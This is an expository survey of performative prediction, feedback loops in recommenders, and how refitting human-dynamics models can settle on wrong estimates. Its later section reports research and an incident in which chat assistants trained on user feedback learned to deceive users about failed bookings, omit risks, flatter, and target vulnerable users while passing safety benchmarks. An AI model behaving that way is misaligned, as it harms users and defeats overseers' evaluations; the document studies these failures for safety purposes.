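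The company with 10,000 viewers has a harder problem than this learner, which has one unknown to estimate and learns something from any action except 0. The company has two unknowns, and it can't separate them by repeating the same action every week, so it gets stuck even without bad luck. *Exploration-exploitation trade-off for continuous-time episodic reinforcement learning with linear-convex models* (2021) gives another example that doesn't depend on bad luck. A controller has two inputs, and its best use of each is proportional to that input's estimated effect. If it estimates that one input has no effect, it never uses that input and so never gets the data that could correct the estimate.

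### When ordinary variation is enough

Some errors that can't be detected from the log do no damage. Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, distinguish *invisible* errors, which leave the data under the optimal controller unchanged, from *harmless* ones, which barely affect the controller's performance. In their simplest example, the next state is a·x + b·u plus noise, where x is the current state and u is the control. Only a + bK can be estimated from data collected under a fixed rule u = K·x. If the objective doesn't penalize control, the best rule is u = −(a/b)·x, and any small invisible error scales a and b by the same factor, which doesn't change the rule. If the objective does penalize control, the best rule depends on more than the ratio a/b, and invisible errors do harm.

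For linear systems with normal noise, when every invisible error is harmless, refitting without further exploration provably works well after a short exploratory start. The learner's expected extra loss then grows no faster than the square of the logarithm of time. There is also a family of systems, including one with a harmful invisible error, for which no learner can guarantee that this loss grows more slowly than the square root of time. *Convergence and Stability of Coupled Belief--Strategy Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (2022) has a related result for players who learn while they play. These players are certain to reach both correct beliefs and the strategies they would use with full information if and only if equilibrium play identifies the true parameter. Under some conditions, they reach those strategies even though their beliefs never settle on the true parameter.

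A manipulation penalty does badly by this standard because it depends directly on e, and the viewers' log can't reveal an error that subtracts some amount from e and adds it to d. Such an error is harmless only if it leaves e on the same side of the limit. If the true effect had been 0.015, the company would still have reached the right verdict with its estimate of 0.01.

Where the error matters, the log needs variation in what people see that isn't fully determined by how their preferences were already going to change. Differences among people don't guarantee this. If the 10,000 viewers have very different rates of drift but all see the same content, the log contains 10,000 different total changes in preference, with no way to separate each person's drift from the effect of the content. In *A Note on Performance Limitations in Bandit Problems with Side Information*, Goldenshluger and Zeevi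 study a choice between two actions when the decision-maker has some information about each case, and prove a limit on what any policy can achieve if that information isn't diverse enough.

Diversity helps when it leads the policy to treat similar people differently. Suppose the feed pushes sensational clips to anyone who watched more than ten hours last month. Viewers who watched 9.9 hours are nearly the same as those who watched 10.1, so if preferences rise by 0.01 a week in the first group and 0.05 in the second, the clips probably caused the difference. This comparison estimates the effect on people near the cut-off, and the heaviest viewers may respond differently.

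Changes in the supply of content can also reveal the model's error. If a strike halves the number of sensational clips for one week, a becomes 0.5. The true rise that week is 0.03, but the company's model predicts 0.045. The gap is 15 times the standard error of a week's average, so a single such week could be enough. This requires that the log record how much each viewer saw, that the effect be roughly proportional to that amount, and that the strike not influence taste in any other way. A large sample doesn't protect against other influences, because anything else that happened that week happened to all 10,000 viewers at once. Several shortages with unrelated causes would be more convincing, as would one that affected only some regions.

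Changes in people over time do not always free a learner from wrong estimates. In Keskin and Zeevi's example, the estimates still got stuck in about 20% of runs when the sensitivity cycled between 2.5 and 4.5, and in about 45% when it wandered at random. The learner escaped in more than 96% of runs when the sensitivity kept moving away from the trap value, which made the responses more informative over time. Keskin and Zeevi also prove that a learner can avoid the trap by re-estimating from a suitably chosen window of recent data. That would not help with the 10,000 viewers, because the action is the same in every window.

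Small variations in a policy can also mislead. Fudenberg and Levine doubt that firms constantly adjusting their prices will keep a bad price for long, but they describe a case in which limited evidence supports the wrong belief. Two countries each grant monopolies to a foreign investor. When one occasionally refuses, the investor moves everything to the other, so refusing appears to drive investment away. If both refused at once, the investor would stay and total welfare would be higher. Similarly, if a few viewers see fewer sensational clips but their friends keep sending them some, their preferences may hardly change, and the company may underestimate the feed's effect on viewers as a group.

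Errors about long sequences are even harder to correct. Fudenberg and Levine note that very patient players will experiment enough to correct false beliefs about play one step away from what normally happens, but false beliefs about play two or more steps away can persist. A week's shortage of clips shows how viewers respond to a week without them, but the natural preference shift may depend on what they would want after a year without them.

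## Where repeated refitting ends up

A company that refits its human-dynamics model every few months produces a sequence of models, each fitted to data that the previous one helped to create. The sequence may settle on one model, cycle among several, or keep drifting. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which it settles. The theory covers any predictive model whose use changes the outcomes it predicts. A company can use it to work out whether refitting will stop changing the model, but a model that has stopped changing may still be wrong about people.

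### Conditions for settling

Perdomo and colleagues describe a model by its parameters θ, and write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying it. They call D the *distribution map*. They assume that a given model always produces the same data, whatever the company deployed before it. A refit collects data under the current model θₜ and picks the parameters with the lowest average loss ℓ on those data:

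θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₜ)

Repeatedly refitting a model to the data produced by its latest deployment is called *repeated risk minimization*. A model is a *performatively stable point* if it is already the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so refitting leaves it unchanged.

Whether the refits reach such a point depends on three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. The strong convexity γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upward in any direction. This curvature gives the loss a single lowest point and keeps that point from moving far when the data move a little.

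If two models differ by one unit, their data differ by at most ε, and the best fits to those data differ by at most εβ/γ. When ε is below γ/β, this factor is less than 1, so every refit brings the model closer to a single stable point, wherever it starts. Cutting the remaining distance by more than nine-tenths takes four refits with a factor of 0.5 and 22 with a factor of 0.9. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that some problems converge no faster than this rate.

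Perdomo and colleagues also show that refitting can fail if any of the conditions is dropped. In one of their examples, θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is ε times the deployed θ, and the loss is proportional to the outcome times the new θ. For a fixed outcome, this loss is a straight line in the new θ, so its lowest point is at one end of the range. If the outcome is positive, refitting sets θ to −1. This makes the next outcome negative, so the next refit sets θ to 1. The model alternates between these two values forever, however weakly people respond to it.

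### A coin that responds to the forecast

A small example from the same paper shows the difference between a stable model and a good one. A coin has a feature X, which is 1 or −1, and the model predicts that its chance of heads is ½ + θX. The true chance is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. The two values of X could stand for two groups of viewers, and heads for a viewer finishing a clip.

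Suppose μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. Before any model is deployed, coins with X = 1 have a 0.6 chance of heads, so the first fit gives θ = 0.1. Deploying that model raises the chance to 0.63, so the next fit gives θ = 0.13, and deploying the new model raises the chance to 0.639. θ converges to μ/(1−ε), or about 0.143, with each refit closing 70% of the remaining gap.

The average squared loss of a deployed model is ¼ − 2μθ + (1−2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1−2ε) = 0.25. This is the *performative optimum*, Perdomo and colleagues' term for the model with the lowest loss on the data it produces itself.

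| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads (X = 1) | Actual chance once deployed | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.630 | 0.2340 |
| Stable point | 0.143 | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.2296 |
| Performative optimum | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.675 | 0.2250 |

The loss is lowest when the model overstates the chance of heads by 7.5 percentage points. The model then pushes the coins further from 50%, which makes their outcomes less uncertain. This lowers the loss by more than the inaccurate predictions raise it.

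A team training a human-dynamics model should be wary of aiming for the performative optimum, because that objective would reward the model for moving people to where their choices are easy to predict. A manipulation penalty should prevent this kind of influence. Repeated refitting doesn't reward it, since each round treats the latest data as fixed.

But the stable model has also influenced the coins, raising their chance of heads from 0.6 to 0.643. Someone with only the final log would find perfectly calibrated predictions. The log would be equally consistent with coins that had a natural bias of 0.143 and were unaffected by predictions.

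### Stable and wrong

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain why stability is easier to check than optimality. A team can check stability by deploying a model, refitting it on the resulting data, and seeing whether it changes. To check that the model is optimal, the team would have to know how every other model would do on the data its own deployment would produce.

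The easy check uses data from only one policy. In the earlier example of 10,000 viewers who all see sensational clips, the company's model passes this check if each refit starts from the previous parameters, even though it underestimates the policy's influence by a factor of four.

Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee of a single stable point doesn't cover this model, because the model's loss isn't strongly convex. Many different splits between drift and influence fit the log equally well, so all of them are stable. Perdomo and colleagues suggest penalizing large parameters when a loss isn't strongly convex. A small penalty would add the missing curvature here, but it would then determine the split between drift and influence.

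In a case like the viewers', better statistics can't close the gap between the stable point and the truth either. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, derive confidence intervals for repeated retraining on finite samples, but these cover only how far sampling noise may have moved the estimate from the stable point.

### When a small change in an estimate flips the policy

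The sensitivity condition requires similar models to produce similar data. A human-dynamics model affects people through a policy optimized against it, and optimization can turn a tiny difference between models into a large difference in what people see. In the viewers' example, the penalty allows an estimated influence of up to 0.02 a week. Estimates of 0.005 and 0.019 lead to the same policy and the same log, but at 0.021 the policy stops showing the clips and the log is completely different. Because the log changes abruptly at the threshold, no finite ε satisfies the condition.

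Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome jumps and no stable point exists. The outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than ½ and 0 otherwise, so the model's prediction alternates between 1 and 0 with each refit.

The company with 10,000 viewers can fall into the same pattern if it trains each model from scratch with a small penalty on large parameters. When everyone sees the clips, the model estimates their influence at 0.025, which is over the limit, so the next policy shows no clips. The next log contains only the true drift of 0.01 and no evidence about the clips, so the penalty pulls the estimate to zero, and the policy after that shows the clips to everyone again. The policy switches at every refit, even though each model is the best fit to the latest log.

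Keeping old logs helps. Fitting the model to one log with the clips and one without them gives almost exactly the right answer, 0.01 for drift and 0.04 for influence, and the policy leaves the clips out. But if the company keeps only the last two logs, it soon discards the one with the clips, the influence estimate falls to zero, and the clips return every third round. If it keeps that log permanently, the estimate stays right for as long as viewers respond as they did then.

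Khorsandi and colleagues studied training on older data in general. Under assumptions somewhat different from those of Perdomo and colleagues, they show that averaging the data from the last two rounds allows convergence when the factor corresponding to εβ/γ is as high as about 1.155, instead of 1. Averaging doesn't change the set of stable points, because the recent logs are all alike once a model has settled. It can therefore help the refits converge, but it doesn't correct the model they converge to.

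### People who carry their changes forward

Viewers whose preferences have changed don't return to their starting point when the company deploys a new model. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) replaces the distribution map with a transition map, in which the next distribution depends on both the deployed model and the current distribution. Refitting has settled when it reaches a *stable pair*, which is a distribution that stays the same under the model and a model that best fits that distribution.

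Memory makes the condition for convergence stricter. Brown and colleagues require ε(1 + β/γ) to be below 1, where ε now limits both the response to a change in the model and how much of a difference between two populations remains after one round. If β and γ are equal, ε must be below ½, compared with below 1 without memory.

The paper gives an example in which the limit of ½ on ε is exact. Everyone has the same outcome. Each round, the new outcome is 1 plus ε times the sum of the previous outcome and the model's prediction, and the model is then refitted to predict the new outcome. With ε = 0.4, the outcome settles at 5. With ε = 0.6, the prediction goes from 1 to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and keeps rising. If the previous outcome had no direct effect on the next one, the outcome would settle at 2.5 even with ε = 0.6.

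A company could try to avoid the problem by refitting only after people have finished adjusting to the current model. Brown and colleagues prove that this also converges under suitable conditions, though it takes more rounds of deployment. Waiting wouldn't make the example with ε = 0.6 converge, since each prediction would then be 2.5 plus 1.5 times the previous one. In their simulation, three groups of loan applicants responded to the lender's model after different delays. Waiting for every group to catch up reduced the number of refits when the response was weak or moderate, but refitting every round took less time overall.

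In the same simulation, the lender's models became highly accurate well before they stopped changing, except when applicants responded very strongly. A team that saw good accuracy after two or three refits could therefore conclude too early that the loop had settled.

Preferences may also change too slowly for repeated refitting to finish. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that drivers adjust to a navigation system within hours, while loan applicants may take years to adjust to a bank's model. They know of no solution when a company must wait for real people to respond. If preferences took six months to settle after each refit, 22 refits would take 11 years.

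Both people's preferences and the makeup of the population can carry over from one refit to the next. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) covers a special case of the stateful theory in which groups grow or shrink depending on how accurately the model predicts for them, as when non-native speakers stop using a speech recognizer that misunderstands them.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their theorems. A company controls its loss function, but it has no clear way to verify that people follow a fixed transition map, let alone to measure ε. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how a real population's data changed over successive model deployments. Experiments therefore use simulated responses, sometimes added to real data such as credit records.

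### Retraining the policy

A refit also produces a new policy, and *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the theory to this case. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a fixed environment, which determines what each action leads to and how much reward it brings. In the paper, both depend on the deployed policy. A policy is performatively stable if it is the best one for the environment it creates. It is performatively optimal if no other policy would earn more reward when each is evaluated in the environment it creates.

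Their simplest example has two actions, which we can think of as showing a documentary or a comedy. If the policy shows documentaries with probability θ, the reward is ½ − εθ for a documentary and ½ + εθ for a comedy, as though an occasional documentary made people enjoy the comedies more. With ε = 0.2, the best policy shows documentaries a quarter of the time, for an average reward of 0.525 per clip. In that policy's log, the reward is 0.55 for comedies and 0.45 for documentaries, so a policy refitted as if these rewards were fixed shows only comedies. The reward for both kinds of clip is then 0.5, and the all-comedy policy is stable.

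*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes earlier work in this field for stopping at stable policies, which are suboptimal, and looks for an algorithm that reaches the optimal one. Whether the optimal policy would be better here depends on the reward. Suppose the reward is engagement minus a penalty for influencing people, and the model that calculates the penalty underestimates that influence. The optimal policy takes full account of how people respond, so it will use the unpenalized influence more than a stable policy would.

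To make repeated retraining converge, Mandal and colleagues subtract a penalty from the objective when the policy concentrates on a few situations and actions. If the penalty has enough weight, the policy changes gradually as the environment changes, and retraining provably converges. But for ten possible situations, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.01, their formula gives a required weight of about two million, which is so large that the reward would hardly affect the policy.

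This figure is a worst case, and the simulations converged with far lower weights. In them, a learner steered an actor across a grid while other agents could override its moves, and those agents adjusted their behaviour every time the learner retrained. With a weight of 1, retraining settled when the agents responded gradually, but not when small differences made them switch almost completely. When the agents responded gradually, retraining settled only if the weight was large enough, and a larger weight made it settle sooner.

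The theory also depends on coverage, because the learner observes the new environment only through the policy it has deployed. For a finite log, Mandal and colleagues require that the next policy use no action in any situation more than B times as often as the current policy does. The amount of data their guarantee requires grows with the square of B. If the next policy would show a kind of clip 100 times as often as the current one, the guarantee requires at least 10,000 times as much data as when B is 1. If the current policy never shows that kind of clip, no amount of data is enough.

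Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, extend the result to a standard theoretical model of large environments, and again need a coverage condition when the learner has only a finite log. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the environment depend on its own previous state as well as on the policy, as people's preferences would. It deploys each policy several times between refits.

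These results still don't cover a human-dynamics model built from neural networks. Mandal and colleagues warn that a stable policy might not exist under general function approximation, which includes such networks.

### When content and preferences evolve together

The theories so far leave open how people respond, beyond limiting the size of the response. Wei and colleagues specify it in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. Two equations describe each round of the loop between their generative model and its users:

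pₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − η)·p_ref(x) + η·pₜ(x)·Hₜ(x)

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − c)·wₜ + c·φₜ₊₁

In the first equation, pₜ(x) is the share of item x in the model's output, and Hₜ(x) is the factor by which users' choices raise or lower that share. A fraction η of the training data consists of outputs that users picked, and the rest comes from a fixed reference distribution p_ref, such as a set of real photographs. In the second equation, wₜ is the users' preference, φₜ₊₁ is the average of the new output's features, and c is how fast people adapt.

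When η is 1, all the training data are outputs that users picked. Suppose the model produces airplanes and cats in equal numbers, and users slightly prefer airplanes, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If they choose as sharply as in the main experiments and c is 0.01, the share of airplanes rises to 73%, 88% and 95% in three rounds, while the users' weight on airplanes rises only from 0.60 to 0.61. The output narrows long before users' tastes change much because each round multiplies the ratio of airplanes to cats by about the same factor.

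Wei and colleagues prove that when η = 1, every item has its own end state, in which the model produces only that item and users want only that item. If items have distinct features, a system that starts close enough to an item's end state is certain to reach it. For items that share no features, the proof requires that item to make up more than 87.5% of the output at the start. In the experiments, the system also locks in to one item when the output starts out much more evenly divided.

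In the main experiments, an image generator produced 10,000 images per round in the ten categories of a standard dataset, and a formula standing in for the users selected 5,000 of them for training. When the initial preference was for airplanes, their share rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. The model converged on cats when the initial preference was for cats.

Adding enough reference data changes the result. For a small enough η, the researchers prove that the system approaches a single end state from any starting point. When 90% of the training data came from the original, evenly balanced dataset, the categories stayed close to even for all 20 rounds, whichever preference the users began with.

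However, the proof doesn't explain that experiment. The theorem requires η to be below about one in ten billion at the sharpness of choice used there, but the experiment used 0.1. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their constants reflect the worst case. The two groups of simulated users also can't have reached the same preferences within 20 rounds, because with c at 0.01, about 82% of the starting preference remains at that point.

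They also tested whether a platform could choose the reference data to protect particular categories at low cost. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the output, and treated images of these as expensive to collect. When a reference set designed to do this made up 33% of the training data, each of the four categories made up between 8.4% and 11.3% of the output. An evenly balanced set at 50% of the training data cost about 7% less but left all four below the target. The balanced set met the target at 80%, but the designed set at 33% cost a third less.

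A single end state suits an engineer who wants predictable behaviour, but it doesn't protect people's initial preferences. In this model, users eventually prefer whatever mix the platform produces. If nine-tenths of the training data came from a balanced reference set, users who leaned towards airplanes would at first keep the output at about 53% airplanes. Over hundreds of rounds, their preference would drift to an even split. Since the end state doesn't depend on what users wanted at the start, whoever chooses the reference data also chooses what users will come to want.

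The result also depends on the strong assumptions that there is one platform, that all users share one preference, and that an item's value is a linear function of its features. The simulated users follow the second equation exactly, so the experiments can't show whether real people would. Wei and colleagues also assume that the platform can observe users' preferences. They leave open the harder case of partial observation, which is the one a company with a human-dynamics model faces.

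## What happened in systems that retrained on their own users' data

Researchers have many times retrained systems on data from simulated users, and companies do the same with real ones. The details of each case that matter most for a human-dynamics model are whether people's preferences could change and which part of the system learned from the new data. A study that holds preferences fixed can show how a retrained system changes people's behavior, but not how it changes their preferences.

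### How retraining changes what people do

Chaney and colleagues simulated a community of 100 users whose tastes never change. Each round, ten new items arrive and each user picks one item they have not picked before. Users can judge almost all of an item's value to them in advance, but they favour items near the top of the list. An item in tenth place gets about 16% of the weight of an item in first place.

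The researchers compared two training schedules. In one, the system showed only new items, in random order, for 50 rounds, then trained once and made recommendations for another 50. In the other, it showed new items for ten rounds and then retrained in each of the next 90, using all the data so far. They tried four common kinds of recommender:

- one that ranks items by popularity;
- one that matches an item's attributes to the user's profile;
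- one that follows the choices of the user's friends;
- matrix factorization, which infers hidden tastes from patterns in who chose what.

For comparison, they also ran a recommender that ordered items at random and an ideal one that ranked them by their true value to each user. All results are averages over ten random seeds.

The researchers measured how alike users became by dividing the number of items both users in a pair had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. Two users with 50 choices each and ten in common score 10/90, or 0.11. People with similar tastes should overlap to some extent, so the researchers subtracted the score the same pair had under ideal recommendations.

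When recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but the difference then faded. With repeated retraining, all four recommenders made users more alike than the ideal one did, and the gap kept growing without a matching gain in value to users. Even randomly paired users became more alike, most of all when the system ranked by popularity. Users whose choices had converged most with their nearest neighbour's generally got the least value.

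However, the number of refits isn't the only difference between the two schedules. The one-off system learned from 50 rounds of choices made without personalized recommendations, while the other started with ten. The one-off system also couldn't recommend anything that arrived after its training, and since users never repeat an item, they gradually used up its best suggestions. Either difference could help explain why the one-off system's effect faded.

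Krauth and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison while testing a causal correction for feedback loops. They compared matrix factorization retrained on ratings of its own recommendations with the same algorithm retrained on ratings of randomly chosen items. Preferences were again fixed. Compared with retraining on random items, retraining on its own recommendations gave users more similar lists in a simulation based on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, but less similar lists in a re-implementation of Chaney and colleagues' simulation.

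Krauth and colleagues conclude that feedback can sometimes reduce homogenization, and that the algorithm's built-in assumptions and the amount of data can matter more than feedback. This is consistent with the earlier result from Chaney and colleagues, who showed that retrained recommenders make users more alike than ideal recommendations would, because a recommender that learns from random data can do that too.

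Another way to isolate the effect of retraining is to run a copy of the system without it. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (2026) simulates recommendations of places to visit in a city and compares each algorithm with an otherwise identical copy that trains only once, at the start. If, say, 40% of venues had no visitors with retraining and 30% had none without it, retraining would account for a quarter of the unvisited venues. For income segregation, the paper counts only the excess over the level found in residents' actual visits.

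Simulations also give conflicting results on whether retraining narrows what each person consumes. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), an online shop periodically retrains its recommender on purchases. Individual customers start buying a wider range of products, while total demand concentrates on fewer of them. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) also retrains periodically, but finds that individual diversity declines over time with every recommender and dataset it tests when users adopt recommendations at a fixed rate. It separates a recommender's immediate effect from the effect of running the loop for longer. This distinction may partly explain the conflicting results.

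In *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) fitted matrix factorization to 94,157 ratings by 1,000 MovieLens users. In each round, the system recommended new films, and the researchers added them to the data with exactly the ratings the model had predicted, then refitted the model. Because the simulated users had no preferences apart from the model's predictions, the new data always agreed with the model, and refitting could not reveal its mistakes.

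Noordeh and colleagues measured diversity as the average distance between films, using over a thousand descriptive tags such as "futuristic" and "scenic". This distance fell from 6.75 before the recommendations began to 6.30 in the tenth round, and kept falling. The recommendations narrowed even though no simulated user reacted to anything, so a company shouldn't take a narrowing feed as evidence that its users' tastes have narrowed.

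The researchers also looked for ratings that would let a single user widen their own recommendations again. They tried three search methods, all of which failed, and concluded that this was infeasible. But they describe the search problem as difficult, so suitable ratings may exist that their methods didn't find.

### When clicks change a person's interests

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a person's interest in an item as a number that changes in response to recommendations and has no upper or lower limit. Interests are *weakly degenerate* if they are certain to move further from their starting point than any given distance, even if they sometimes come back. They are *strongly degenerate* if their distance from the starting point grows without limit and stays large. On a scale with fixed ends, such as 0 to 1, the equivalent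 is a move towards one of the ends.

The paper's two main theorems concern one item that the system shows forever. After each showing, the person's interest in the item changes by a partly random amount.

Weak degeneracy follows if there is some level of interest at or above which interest can always rise, and at or below which it can always fall, and if the chances of each vary smoothly with interest. Even an interest that wanders at random, regardless of clicks, meets these mild conditions, so we can learn little about feedback from the result.

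Strong degeneracy requires two more conditions. Each change in interest must be limited in size, and each showing must tend to raise interest that is high enough, and lower interest that is low enough, by at least some fixed amount. Interest is then certain to head for one extreme or the other. The second condition fits people who like something more each time they see it, or dislike it more if they already disliked it. It doesn't fit someone who gets tired of a favourite, so whether the theorem applies depends on the person and the content.

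In the paper's simulation, a system chooses five of 100 items to show at each step. The person clicks on an item with a probability of 50% if their interest in it is 0, 73% if it is 1, and 95% if it is 3. A click changes the interest by an amount δ that is specific to the item, and the lack of a click changes it by the same amount in the other direction. Jiang and colleagues tested five ways of choosing items, which they ranked from fastest to slowest drift, based on 30 runs of 5,000 steps:

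1. Optimal Oracle knows δ for every item and shows the five with the highest values.
2. Oracle knows the person's current interests exactly and shows the five items they like most.
3. Thompson sampling estimates how often the person clicks on each item, draws a plausible click rate for each from its estimates, and shows the items with the highest draws.
4. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to its estimates for items it has rarely shown.
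5. Random selection ignores interests.

With every method except random selection, the items shown and the person's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items.

The paper states that interest in every item goes to an extreme, but this doesn't follow from its rule, which draws δ from the range −0.01 to 0.01. When δ is negative, a click lowers interest and a missed click raises it. Interest in about half of the items should therefore tend back towards zero, and the lasting drift comes from the other half.

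Only Thompson sampling and UCB learn from clicks. The two oracles produced faster drift without any retraining, because they had the correct information from the start and never showed items just to learn more. Optimal Oracle resembles a policy optimized against a perfectly accurate human-dynamics model with no manipulation penalty. It chooses items by how much they change the person, and it changed people fastest. Refitting the model to be more accurate could therefore make a policy optimized against it better at influencing people, unless a manipulation penalty prevents this.

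Random selection also led to drift, though slowly, because it kept showing the same 100 items. If real interests behaved this way, the natural preference shift under a random reference policy would include a slow move towards extremes, and a penalty that used this shift as its baseline would not penalize that move.

Jiang and colleagues suggest continually adding new items so that the system doesn't have to keep showing the same ones. In their tests over 10,000 steps, growing the pool from 100 items to 600 stopped drift under random selection and very nearly stopped it under UCB. Thompson sampling needed five new items at every step, which brought the pool to about 50,000. The oracles still caused drift at every growth rate tested.

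This remedy assumes that interest in one item is independent of interest in the others. A platform may add thousands of true-crime clips a day, but if watching one increases interest in the rest, they count as a single item in this model.

### Evidence from real platforms

The two simulation papers that disagree about diversity both explain why field evidence is hard to get. Platforms restrict access to their systems and data, researchers can observe the systems only briefly, and others can rarely reproduce the results.

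The observational studies that Jiang and colleagues cite conflict. Nguyen and colleagues found in 2014 that the films MovieLens recommended and the films its users engaged with both became less diverse over time. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic found in 2015 that people's own choices contributed more to echo chambers on Facebook than the algorithm did. Several studies of online news found evidence against such effects. Algorithmic confounding also makes it hard to tell how much of any narrowing the recommender caused.

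A randomized experiment can at least show the effect of a change to the feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports one from a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. For a week in 2022, the platform promoted short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, it raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group.

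About 18% of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. The campaign was meant to reduce late-night use, but among treated users it increased late-night use by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. The effects lasted for weeks after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had underestimated some people's interest in celebrities, so it seldom showed them celebrity content and got little evidence of its mistake. The reminders produced that evidence, and the recommender updated its estimates and showed more celebrity content even after the boost had ended. If this is right, the platform's ordinary logs had kept the error in place, and a brief change in what people saw was enough to reveal it. Correcting the error also led people to stay up later on the app.

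The experiment doesn't prove this explanation, because the platform randomized the boost and not the retraining. The recommender kept learning from both groups, so we can't see what the reminders would have done with a frozen recommender. The reminders might instead have made some viewers more interested in celebrities, and the recommender might then have responded to that new interest. Luo and colleagues point to changes in the kinds of content people saw, and to differences between users who had seen more or less celebrity content before the campaign. But a recommender responding to a new interest could also shift the feed towards related content. A human-dynamics model would have to distinguish interests users already had from interests the feed created, and this experiment didn't measure preferences separately from behaviour.

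### Chat assistants that learn from user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) retrained a chat assistant over several rounds in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. In each round, the assistant talked with simulated users, and another language model rated its replies as those users would. The researchers treated the best and worst ratings as thumbs up and thumbs down and trained the next version on them.

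The conversations were of four kinds:

| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful desire, such as drug use | To encourage it |
| Booking | Not admitting that the booking tool had failed | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | The user trying the action and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
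| Politics | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. The first version of the experiment assumed that every user gave ratings of this kind, which is unrealistic, particularly for therapy. A second version therefore repeated the therapy conversations with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognize those users from background information in the conversation and gave them harmful encouragement, while responding appropriately to everyone else.

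A human-dynamics model that predicted only averages would miss most of the harm from such behaviour. If a policy shifts a preference by 0.5 in 2% of people and doesn't affect anyone else, the average shift is 0.01. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity also failed to detect the behaviour. With 2% of users vulnerable, the retrained assistant scored no worse on them than the original.

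Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the harmful behaviour by mixing in safety data. This did little, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the benchmark scores. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, it stopped the assistant from lying about success, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead. A manipulation penalty could have the same problem if its model of people detects only some forms of influence.

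The researchers retrained the policy each round but left the simulated users unchanged, so the study covers only half of a refit. Conversations lasted one or two turns, and only the advice conversations let the assistant influence a decision that affected later ratings. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was so unstable that it did not increase the harm much further. The study involved no real users, partly because the situations raised ethical concerns.

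OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

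Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. The user test relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. This is much the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in the test.

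OpenAI began the release on a Thursday and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. The problem, sycophancy, was relatively easy to find because it is visible in individual replies. A gradual change in what users want from an assistant would be harder to find, since no single reply would reveal it.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could discourage empty flattery, but an assistant can also increase long-term satisfaction by making people easier to satisfy. Neither statement reports any measurement of whether the update changed users' views or preferences, and the few days it was live would have been too short to measure a gradual change.

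### Choosing a model by how well it does later

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study when a system trained to predict people will learn to change them. They use *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change in the data caused by the algorithm itself, which is much the same as performative drift. If such a change would improve the algorithm's performance, there is an incentive to cause it. The incentive is *hidden* if the training method doesn't lead the algorithm to act on it, and *revealed* if the method would do so given enough training.

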